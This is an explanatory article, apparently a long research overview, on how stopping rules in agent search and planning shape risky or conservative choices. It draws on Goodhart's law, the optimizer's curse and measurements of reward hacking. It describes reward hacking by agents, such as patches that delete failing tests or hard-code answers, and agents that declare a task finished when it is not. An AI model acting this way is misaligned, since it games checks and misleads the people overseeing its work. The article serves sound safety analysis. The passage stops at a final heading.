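# How stopping rules in agentic search and planning shape risky or conservative behaviour

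## What is a stopping rule, and where do agents use one?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that works on a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Many agents also plan by generating several possible courses of action and comparing them before committing to one. A program can always generate one more plan or take one more step, so designers need a stopping rule, the condition that ends a search or an agent's run. They can set the stopping point in advance, have the program calculate it as it goes, let the agent decide when to stop, or decide themselves.

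Engineers mostly choose these rules with cost in mind. But a rule that ends a search also affects which plan the agent carries out, and a rule that ends a run affects the state in which the agent leaves its work.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix three failing tests of a website's login code. A plan here is a patch (a set of changes to the code) or the series of steps that leads to one. The agent could write thousands of different patches, so the system ranks them by a proxy score, which in this case might be the share of tests that pass. The programmer wants login code that lets the right people in and keeps everyone else out, and a patch's true value is how well it does that. The proxy score and the true value usually agree, but they differ when a patch deletes the failing tests or hard-codes the answers the tests expect. Such a patch is an exploit, meaning that it uses a loophole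 to get a high proxy score despite its low true value.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write the search as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{A}(\pi, Q, C)} V(p)$$

Here $V(p)$ is the score of plan $p$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the search procedure, which reaches only some of the possible plans. Which ones it reaches depends on the model's tendencies $\pi$, the problem $Q$ and the computing budget $C$. The formula does not include a plan's true value. A bigger budget enlarges the set of plans over which the maximum is taken, but does not change how plans are scored.

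In practice, the score can be more than one step removed from what people want. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) give a software patch a reward of 1 if it passes all required tests and 0 otherwise. They train a language model to predict that result without running the tests. This requires much less infrastructure, and it makes the score a prediction of the result of tests, which in turn check for what the programmer cares about.

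### The main procedures and where each one ends

Best-of-n has the simplest stopping rule. The model writes n candidates independently, then stops, whatever their quality. A verifier (a program or model that scores or checks candidates) scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring candidate. With n = 1 there is no selection, only the base policy, meaning the model's behaviour without search. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) applies best-of-n to 500 real software problems. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives every patch a score between 0 and 1. The tests that determine whether the patch works run only after the system has chosen one. Selecting by an imperfect score can help a lot. When Sun and colleagues used their learned test predictor to choose the best of eight patches, their agent's success rate rose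 from 55.0% to 68.2%.

Beam search builds plans step by step. At each step it extends every partial plan in several ways, scores the results and keeps only the best few. The designer fixes how many to keep (the width) and how many steps to take (the depth). *Bastion* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, describes this division of effort as a width-by-depth allocation. With a width of three, the search in the login job would keep three unfinished repairs after each step and permanently discard the others.

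Tree search keeps the other branches and can return to them. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that repeatedly takes the most promising page reached so far, scores it, and tries up to five next actions from there. The score is the average of 20 judgements by a language model, each worth 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the way and 0 for failure. The search ends when a page's score reaches a set threshold or after 20 pages, and no branch runs deeper than five actions.

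Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known variant, works in rounds of four phases. It walks down the existing tree to a promising point, adds a new step, estimates how things would turn out from there, and updates the averages of every point along the path. On the way down it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward of taking that action at point $s$, and the $N$ terms count visits. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how much that matters. The budget is a number of rounds or an amount of time, according to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021). For code, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, give 16 to 64 rounds as typical. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, used the method on jobs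 much like the login repair. Their system stores each version of the code so that the agent can return to it, drops a branch after several low scores in a row, and hides from the agent the tests that decide success.

Two tree searches with the same budget can end differently. The searches in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) stop at the first complete solution or when the budget runs out. The search in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) generally keeps going after finding a valid answer and uses the rest of its budget to explore alternatives. On the login job, an agent using the first rule would submit the first complete patch, while an agent using the second would compare that patch with any others it found, including more unusual ones.

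Iterative planning with a learned world model comes mostly from robotics. A world model is a trained program that predicts the results of a series of actions. In the usual procedure, the cross-entropy method, the planner draws a batch of random plans, predicts each one's outcome with the world model, keeps the few best, and draws the next batch from plans similar to those. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses 30 rounds of 300 plans each, or 9,000 imagined plans for one decision. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) stops after 15 rounds in one of its settings and executes only the first action of the best plan.

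Planners also differ in what they do when the search ends. *LeWorldModel* takes the average of the final distribution, while *Bilinear World Models* (2026) executes the single lowest-cost plan found at any point in the search. The second choice presumably depends more on the world model being right about one extreme case. More rounds carry a related risk, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimising against the same imperfect predictor can amplify its bias. For the login tests, an agent using this procedure would draft a batch of patches, predict the test results with a model like the one in *SWE-World*, base the next batch on the best patches, and submit one after a fixed number of rounds.

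The last procedure, the tool-using agent loop, does its work directly. Anthropic's developer documentation page *agent loop* uses the same job as its example. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the login code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes a closing message without calling a tool, which ends the loop. The loop can also end because the model reaches its token limit, refuses, or reaches a developer's cap on turns or spending. A cap of two turns would have ended this run after the model read the files but before it fixed anything. Some agents also have a quit option, an action that ends the task unfinished, with or without handing it to a person.

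### Five kinds of stopping rule

Across these procedures the rules fall into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | What ends the search or run | In the login job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A set number of samples, rounds, turns, tokens, dollars or minutes runs out | Keep the best of 16 patches |
| Score threshold | A candidate's proxy score reaches a set level | Take the first patch that passes all three tests |
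| Horizon limit | The planner has looked a set number of steps ahead | Compare plans of at most five edits or commands |
| The agent's own decision | The model declares the job done, or quits | The agent writes its closing message |
| Halt from outside | A person, monitor or permission system steps in | The programmer interrupts when the agent opens the customer database |

Taking the first option that reaches a threshold is called satisficing. Unlike the other rules in the table, a horizon limit ends the lookahead rather than the run, so an agent can look five steps ahead, act, and look five steps ahead again. How far to look depends partly on the compute required. Shallow lookahead needs little compute but is short-sighted, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). Deep tree search explores exponentially more futures and needs correspondingly more compute.

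Most working systems combine several rules. Koh and colleagues use a budget, a threshold and a depth limit within each search, and cap the whole run at five executed actions. The loop in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) checks signals that need little computation before those that need more, and has a final cap that applies regardless of the other settings.

Tool-using agents, though, mostly stop when the model decides to. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, checked what determines whether a run continues in 17 widely used agent frameworks. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model produces, three rely on rules in the surrounding program, and the documentation for the last does not make clear which it uses. They picked the frameworks by hand, so the proportions are only indicative. Hard caps end the run if the signal does not, but reaching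 one is no evidence that the task is complete. The signal can also be ambiguous. In OpenHands, a system for coding agents, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", even if the agent stopped working halfway through the task, and even though OpenHands has a separate status for being stuck.

A budget and the agent's own decision to stop are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports on agents that knew their budget and faced a source that kept failing. They answered at the eighth action when they had eight and at the sixteenth when they had sixteen, with roughly twice as many useless calls and no more success. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents that wrote game-playing programs were not told of any budget. Sessions in which performance had not levelled off still tended to end at a length characteristic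 of the model, so an agent that stops by itself has not necessarily stopped for a good reason.

### What counts as risky and as conservative

From here on, risky behaviour means accepting unusual plans whose high score may be an error or whose side effects are unknown. Conservative behaviour means staying near what the base policy usually does, or stopping. For example, a patch that replaces the site's entire login system and passes every test is risky even if it is a real improvement, while a two-line change of the sort the model usually writes is conservative even if it misses the bug.

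This kind of risk can arise without bad intent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set aside a category of harm they call mistakes, in which the AI system does not know that its outputs will do damage. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. A planner could give that plan a high score because its scoring does not account for the needed maintenance.

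Stopping early can also cause harm. One test case of Wang and colleagues is a request to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify all participants. If the agent stops after the first step, the calendar is correct but the participants will turn up at the old time, which is arguably worse than never having started. They also show a run in which a model had to bring a phone's data speed up to at least 200 megabits per second, measured 27.5, and declared the job done. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, notes that continuing can compound risk, while stopping too early turns an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer. In Liu's design, the agent may report completion only if a separate program can trace every required claim to recorded evidence. If that check fails, the agent continues, and declaring it stuck requires a further test of whether any way forward remains.

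### Stopping before anything happens, and stopping midway

An agent can stop searching over imagined plans at any point without affecting anything outside the simulation. This is much of the appeal of world models. Many actions on a real computer are irreversible or hard to undo, as *R-WoM* (2025) points out, so the agent simulates them first. In an example from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), an agent locked in a room simulates both breaking down the door and crawling through an air vent before it does either. The danger is that the agent may then choose a plan that scored highest because of an error. Limiting the search reduces the number of plans that the proxy score has to rank correctly.

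Once an agent is acting, a limit reduces how much more it can change in the world. The limit doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it may interrupt a task when stopping does the most harm.

Which of the two situations applies depends more on where the actions take effect than on what the procedure is called. Best-of-n can have real effects despite sounding like pure search. Koh and colleagues point out that when the candidates are whole agent runs, each run has to finish before anyone can score it. Sixteen attempts to buy a plane ticket could therefore result in sixteen tickets. Their tree search also executes its actions on the simulated website and resets the site to go back. They write that designers would have to exclude actions such as placing an order in real use, while programming is more forgiving because one can undo or reset the work. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and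 colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions into its search. It postpones actions that look destructive, such as submitting a form, until there is good reason to take them. After executing one, it discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page, since going back is no longer safe.

The login job can be either search or action. If the agent works in a copy of the code, even forty edits are still a search until someone merges the result. If it has access to the live site, every command counts as an action.

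Controls on a running agent also differ in whether they act before or after a step. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer block a tool call before it runs, but its spending cap compares costs only after each response has arrived, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of one response. For agents that manage live computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that the surrounding system mechanically halt the agent when the budget is spent, required evidence is missing, a check fails, or the agent asks for more than its permissions allow. The agent must then stop, escalate or roll back its changes. Somebody has to choose among these in advance, including whether a halted login repair leaves the half-edited file in place or restores the old one.

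## Why would a longer search pick a stranger plan?

The base policy reaches the highest of 1,000 scores only about once in 1,000 attempts. A longer search therefore tends to end on a plan that the model would hardly ever produce in a single attempt. In the login job, most patches will change a condition or two. Among a thousand patches, one might improve the code by reorganising it and another might let in the test accounts without checking their passwords, and both could pass every test.

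One can write any plan's proxy score as

$$\text{proxy score} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

where the error is positive if the scoring overrates the plan. The plan that comes top has a high true value, a large positive error, or some of both. Each extra candidate is another chance to find a better plan and also another chance to find a more overrated one, and the score doesn't show which of the two has happened.

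### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts, who advise on choices such as how to develop an oil field, had already described part of this problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a simple example of the curse. An analyst estimates the values of three options, each worth exactly zero. The errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate taken alone is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The highest of four averages 1.03, and the highest of ten averages 1.54, even though the option the analyst picks is still worth zero.

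The general proof is short. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate $s_i$, and $j$ the option with the highest true value $v_j$. Then

$$s_i - v_i \ge s_j - v_j$$

because $i$ has at least as high an estimate as $j$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since nobody chose $j$ for its estimate. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so it must average zero or more.

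Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced the original paper's figure of 0.22 to a mistake in their simulation.) Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If a broken test machine makes every login patch fail the same extra test, the ranking stays the same.

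*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n, using the auction term "winner's curse" for the way the highest bid tends to exceed what the item is worth. A search that samples more candidates is more likely to choose one whose score greatly overstates its quality.

None of this is yet a reason to search less. Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that if ordinary noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. It will be worth less than its score suggests, but on average more than the lower-scoring options. A longer search can make the outcome worse only if the errors are more harmful than ordinary noise.

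### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

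Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and two of them matter most for a search over plans. Regressional Goodhart is roughly the optimizer's curse, in which selecting by an imperfect score also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from circumstances where the usual link between score and value no longer holds.

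*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the regressional and extremal effects with basketball, where height goes with ability. In the regressional example, a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6′3″. In the extremal example, a scout who searched the whole world by height alone would have signed Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

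The remaining mechanisms are causal and adversarial. A causal failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without teaching them anything. In an adversarial failure, another party with different goals exploits the metric. A patch that deletes the failing tests is arguably a causal case, since it changes the measurement itself.

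Extremal Goodhart can occur even when the scoring has no bug. Garrabrant describes a case in which score and true value are correlated, but only combinations inside a circle are possible. The top scorer among a few random points will usually have a high true value too. As the number of points grows, the limits of what is possible come to matter more than the correlation, and the top scorer moves towards the edge of the circle where the score is highest but the true value is only average.

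### One exploit in a thousand

An invented example shows how the gains and losses combine. A system uses best-of-n to choose a plan. Ordinary plans have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each one's score equals its true value. One plan in 1,000 is an exploit, which scores 2 but has a true value of −1.

If there is an exploit among the candidates, it wins, because no ordinary plan scores above 1. The chance of that is $1 - 0.999^n$. Otherwise the system picks the best of $n$ ordinary plans, which is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. The expected true value is therefore

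$$0.999^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} - \left(1 - 0.999^n\right)$$

| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value, exploit worth −1 | Average true value, exploit worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 22 | 2.2% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 | −5.96 |

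The average score keeps rising as the search gets longer. But with the milder exploit, the true value peaks at n = 22, and searching 1,000 plans does much worse than taking the first plan found.

The peak comes early because each new candidate adds less benefit than the last but carries the same risk. The second candidate raises the expected value of the best ordinary plan by 0.17, the 23rd by 0.0018 and the 101st by 0.0001. Each candidate also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, and replacing a nearly perfect plan with an exploit lowers the value by almost 2. The expected loss is therefore about 0.002 per candidate, which first exceeds the gain at the 23rd candidate.

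If the exploit is worth −10, the expected loss per candidate rises to about 0.011 and the peak moves to n = 9. In general, if a fraction $p$ of plans are exploits and each is worth $-d$, the best number of candidates in this example is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p\,(1+d)}}$$

Even a developer who knows exactly how common exploits are can't choose the stopping point without some idea of how much damage they do. The appropriate search length grows with the square root of how rare exploits are, so making them a hundred times rarer justifies a search only ten times as long.

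Short test searches would reveal little of this. If the developer runs 50 trial searches with ten candidates each, there is a 61% chance that no exploit turns up. If the developer then raises n to 1,000, most searches end in an exploit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because a proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation and then fail abruptly under strong optimisation.

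The example makes the exploit unrealistically easy to spot, because anyone who knew that ordinary plans never score above 1 could reject a plan that scores 2. Smith and Winkler propose a similar remedy, which is to combine each estimate with one's prior beliefs and choose by the adjusted figure. This would help less in the login job, because a patch with hard-coded answers gets the same full marks as a real repair. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that anyone's prior beliefs will remain reliable for judging plans that a search has optimised to look good by those same beliefs.

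### Distance from the base policy

Researchers usually measure how far a search has moved from the base policy with a quantity called KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_1) = \sum_y \pi_n(y) \log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

Here $\pi_1(y)$ is the probability that the base policy writes plan $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the probability that best-of-n picks it. The fraction is how many times likelier the search makes that plan. The formula averages the logarithm of this number over the plans that the search picks, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the result is at most

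$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. Many papers treated this expression as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best that any search can do is to give the better answer every time, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The expression is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same thing twice.

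The distance from the base policy grows slowly, as the logarithm of the number of candidates, n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that best-of-n is something like drawing from the top 1/n of the base policy's outputs. Those outputs become about n times as likely as before, so the distance is roughly log n. Doubling the number of candidates adds at most about 0.7 nats, and reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 candidates.

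Model training often relies on the same measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual safeguard, a KL divergence penalty that discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically train to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true value began to fall.

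Neither 10 nats nor any other distance is safe in general, because the formula for KL divergence leaves out true value, and therefore how much damage an exploit does. In the one-in-1,000 example, the decline starts at about 2.1 nats if the exploit is worth −1 and at about 1.3 nats if it is worth −10.

The slow growth of the limit on the distance is also misleading. Going from 16 candidates to 256 multiplies that limit by about 2.5, but it multiplies the chance of picking the exploit by about fourteen, from 1.6% to 23%. Counting candidates gives a more informative limit. Best-of-n can pick an exploit only if at least one of the n candidates is an exploit, so the chance is at most n times the chance under the base policy.

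Outside best-of-n, even that limit disappears. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the cost of making a rare output more common. If the base policy produces it with probability $q$ and the new policy with a much larger but still small probability $a$, the KL divergence is about

$$a \log \frac{a}{q}$$

If the base policy produces an exploit once in a million attempts and a new policy produces it once in a hundred, the exploit has become 10,000 times as common. The KL divergence between the two policies is still less than a tenth of a nat, because it averages over everything the new policy does, and 99% of the time that policy behaves as before.

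### When the argument fails

If the score is exact, searching more candidates can only help. Without the exploits, the average true value in the example keeps rising towards 1. Demski and Garrabrant write that none of these problems would arise if a system directly optimised what people wanted.

The score doesn't have to be exact everywhere, since an error matters only if it can make a plan score highest. If the exploit scored 0.5 instead of 2, it would still be badly overrated, but a search of 100 candidates would practically never pick it, because some ordinary plan would almost certainly score higher.

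Errors among the top-scoring plans are also tolerable if very high scores still come largely from high true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call one such case benign Goodhart. As selection becomes stricter, the score becomes less useful for judging which of the remaining plans is better, yet their average true value keeps increasing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether a system is in this position depends on how often very large errors occur. It also depends on whether the errors are related to true value. Kwa and colleagues can guarantee good results when extreme errors are rare and unrelated to true value, but they think the errors of real reward models probably are related to it.

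Finally, best-of-n cannot pick an exploit that the base policy never writes. Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method that repeatedly alters a text to raise its score. With a budget of 1,000 rounds, it found a text that a reward model scored at 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. The chat model's probability of writing that text was around 1 in 10<sup>582</sup>, so best-of-n would not have found it with any feasible number of samples. Such exploits are therefore a much smaller risk for best-of-n than for a planner that builds each new batch of plans from the best plans in the last batch.

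## When does one more sample make best-of-n worse?

Best-of-n is an easy kind of search to study because researchers can draw a large pool of answers, check the true value of each, and calculate how good the selected answer would be for any n up to the size of the pool. In most cases tested so far, the selected answer keeps improving as n grows, or levels off. In others it gets worse, sometimes from the second candidate on and sometimes only after hundreds.

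### A rise and then a fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and checked the gold score of the answer it selected.

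The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start and $\beta$ how soon the improvement fades. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxy models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

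The formula implies that the gain declines slowly after its peak. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and reaches zero at twice that distance, which takes far more candidates because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaked at n = 100, it would reach zero at about n = 5 million. In the one-in-1,000 example, by contrast, true value dropped below its starting point before n reached 300. Each extra sample presumably does less damage when the reward model is slightly wrong about many answers than when it is badly wrong about a few.

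These results are for GPT-3-era models. The experiment measures how far a small model's scores drift from those of a larger "gold" model, which may differ from how far either model's scores drift from people's judgement.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible shapes, one of which is a rise followed by a fall. The shape depends on how true value changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the score range.

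| Among the lowest scores, a higher score means | Among the highest scores, a higher score means | As n grows, average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher true value | Higher true value | Keeps rising |
| Higher true value | Lower true value | Rises, then falls (reward hacking) |
| Lower true value | Higher true value | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| Lower true value | Lower true value | Falls from the start |

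The theorem behind this table, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", shows that as n rises, average true value either moves in one direction only or reverses direction exactly once. This holds if true value lies within fixed limits and raising n steadily shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, as it does in best-of-n. Despite the title, a decline is inevitable only if the very highest scores go with lower true value.

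Expected value can change direction more than once as n grows, so even the conclusion that it turns at most once is too strong. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of answers are worth 0, the next 9.9% are worth 1, the next 0.099% are worth 0 and the top 0.001% are worth 1. The expected value is then about 0.10 for a single answer, 0.95 for the highest-scoring of 50, 0.06 for the highest-scoring of 5,000 and practically 1 for the highest-scoring of a million, so it turns twice. The proof seems to go wrong by applying a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

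Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a weaker version that allows for such cases. In their version, the best-of-n curve turns no more often than the curve of true value against score. The four shapes therefore cover every case in which true value turns at most once as the score rises. If it turns more than once, a developer who sees a decline can't conclude that it will continue.

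### Why the highest scores decide the result

The proof by Gui and colleagues starts from an identity that Khalaf's group had also used. Rank all the answers that the model might write to a prompt by their proxy score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of the answers at position $u$. The average true value of the winner is then

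$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The winner ranks below $u$ only if all n candidates do, which has probability $u^n$. The derivative of that probability, $n u^{n-1}$, measures how often the winner comes from each position. The formula averages the true value over all positions, using this factor as the weight, so the result depends only on the order of the scores and not on their size.

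A single candidate is equally likely to come from anywhere in the ranking, but the winner among 64 has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1%. For large n, the winner comes from the top 1/n about 63% of the time, and most of the remaining winners rank just below that. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can therefore change the average result by at most 1% of the range of true values when n = 10, but it largely decides the result when n is several thousand.

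The usual tests of reward models can miss this problem because they measure how well the model ranks answers on average, and a long search would never select most of those answers.

The effect of one more sample follows from similar reasoning. An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The chance that the current best ranks below $u$ and the newcomer ranks above it is $u^n(1-u)$, so the gain is

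$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in true value at position $u$. The weight is greatest at $u = n/(n+1)$. Whether a 65th candidate helps or harms thus depends mainly on whether true value is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile of scores.

### Three kinds of error and an exception

Whether true value declines at the highest scores depends on the kind of scoring errors. A very high score can come from a good answer with a large error in its favour, or from a bad answer with an even larger one. The less likely the larger error is relative to the smaller one, the more likely the answer is good.

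In the simplest case, half of the answers are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and the score is the true value plus an independent random error. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 on a good answer or 10 on a bad one. The table gives the share of good answers among those with a given score, for four kinds of error.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Normal errors, twice as wide on bad answers |
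|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% | Almost 0% |

With normal (Gaussian) errors, an error of 10 is more than 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. An extreme score therefore almost certainly belongs to a good answer, and a longer search keeps helping, though more and more slowly. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is, so the benefit of searching levels off.

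The heavy-tailed errors in the table follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score is therefore hardly any evidence that the answer is good, and a very long search does no better than a single answer chosen at random. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates in this case is 11.

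The last column shows the exception. If the errors are largest on bad answers, bad answers get the highest scores, so even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent, normally distributed noise could not have produced the fall they measured. Under the newer theory, a small proportion of heavy-tailed errors is enough to produce one. Even if only one answer in a million receives such an error, the true value of the chosen answer will eventually return to the average, but at a much larger n, so no test with a limited number of candidates can rule this out.

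### Finding the turning point

Gui and colleagues derive a rule that stops at the first n where one more sample has no expected gain. A developer estimates this gain by averaging true value at each rank, using a pool of answers whose true value is known. The rule is optimal if $Q$ has a single peak, meaning that true value rises with the score up to some point and then falls. If true value dips and then recovers, the rule stops at the dip. Gui and colleagues also advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

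HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the same turning point with calculus. It treats n as a continuous quantity and solves

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $V(n)$ changes with n, so it is zero at the peak. HedgeTune finds the solution numerically and rounds it to a whole number. It needs only the proxy scores and true scores of a sample of answers, not the language model's probabilities.

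Getting the true scores is the difficult part. Khalaf's group suggest getting them once, for calibration, from a stronger reward model or a language model judge that is too expensive for routine use. But if the stronger model overrates the same answers as the usual reward model, the calibration will put the turning point too late or miss it.

### How often does the decline happen?

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated scores, with 162 combinations of error type, distribution of true values, and correlation between score and true value. In the 54 combinations that best match the theory's assumptions, as n grew, true value peaked and then fell in 24, kept rising in 20, and levelled off or showed no clear trend in 10. The 24 declines occurred with the four heaviest-tailed error types, at all six levels of correlation.

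These counts don't measure how common declines are in practice, because the researchers chose which errors to simulate. They show that a higher correlation delays the decline without preventing it. For the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from n = 12 to n = 32. In another test, where errors were largest on bad answers, true value declined at four of the six correlation levels, including one at which the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

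The next test used four real reward models to score answers to 500 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A language model generated 256 answers to each problem. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, the share of correct answers did not clearly decline for any of them as n grew. With one model, Tulu-3 8B, it peaked at n = 64, but the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answers, the share peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

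The missing question was probably not the whole cause. In a control test, the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The peak then came at n = 96, again without a clear decline. The answer-only test had instead put the answer where the user's message normally goes, and this unfamiliar format may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. If so, a formatting mistake in a developer's code could make a harmless n harmful.

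The broadest evidence comes from public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was more accurate than the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation, on a set of short Python problems called MBPP+.

Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and then a fall. With it, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. Three others clearly lowered this share from the second candidate on, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. The incorrect programs that scored highest looked polished, in that they were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to contain documentation, but they were less likely to contain examples or checks.

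A simple accuracy check would have revealed these failures. On the Python problems, the six reward models preferred a correct program to an incorrect one only 39% to 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. Across all 65 combinations, this check was about as good as the new measure based on the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help.

The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku had. A developer who switches to a new language model would therefore need to recheck the limit on n, even with the same reward model.

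Declines were rare in this data, but the answers came from four small models from 2024, and n went no higher than 32. With so few samples, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores would hardly have shown up.

### Stopping by the scores alone

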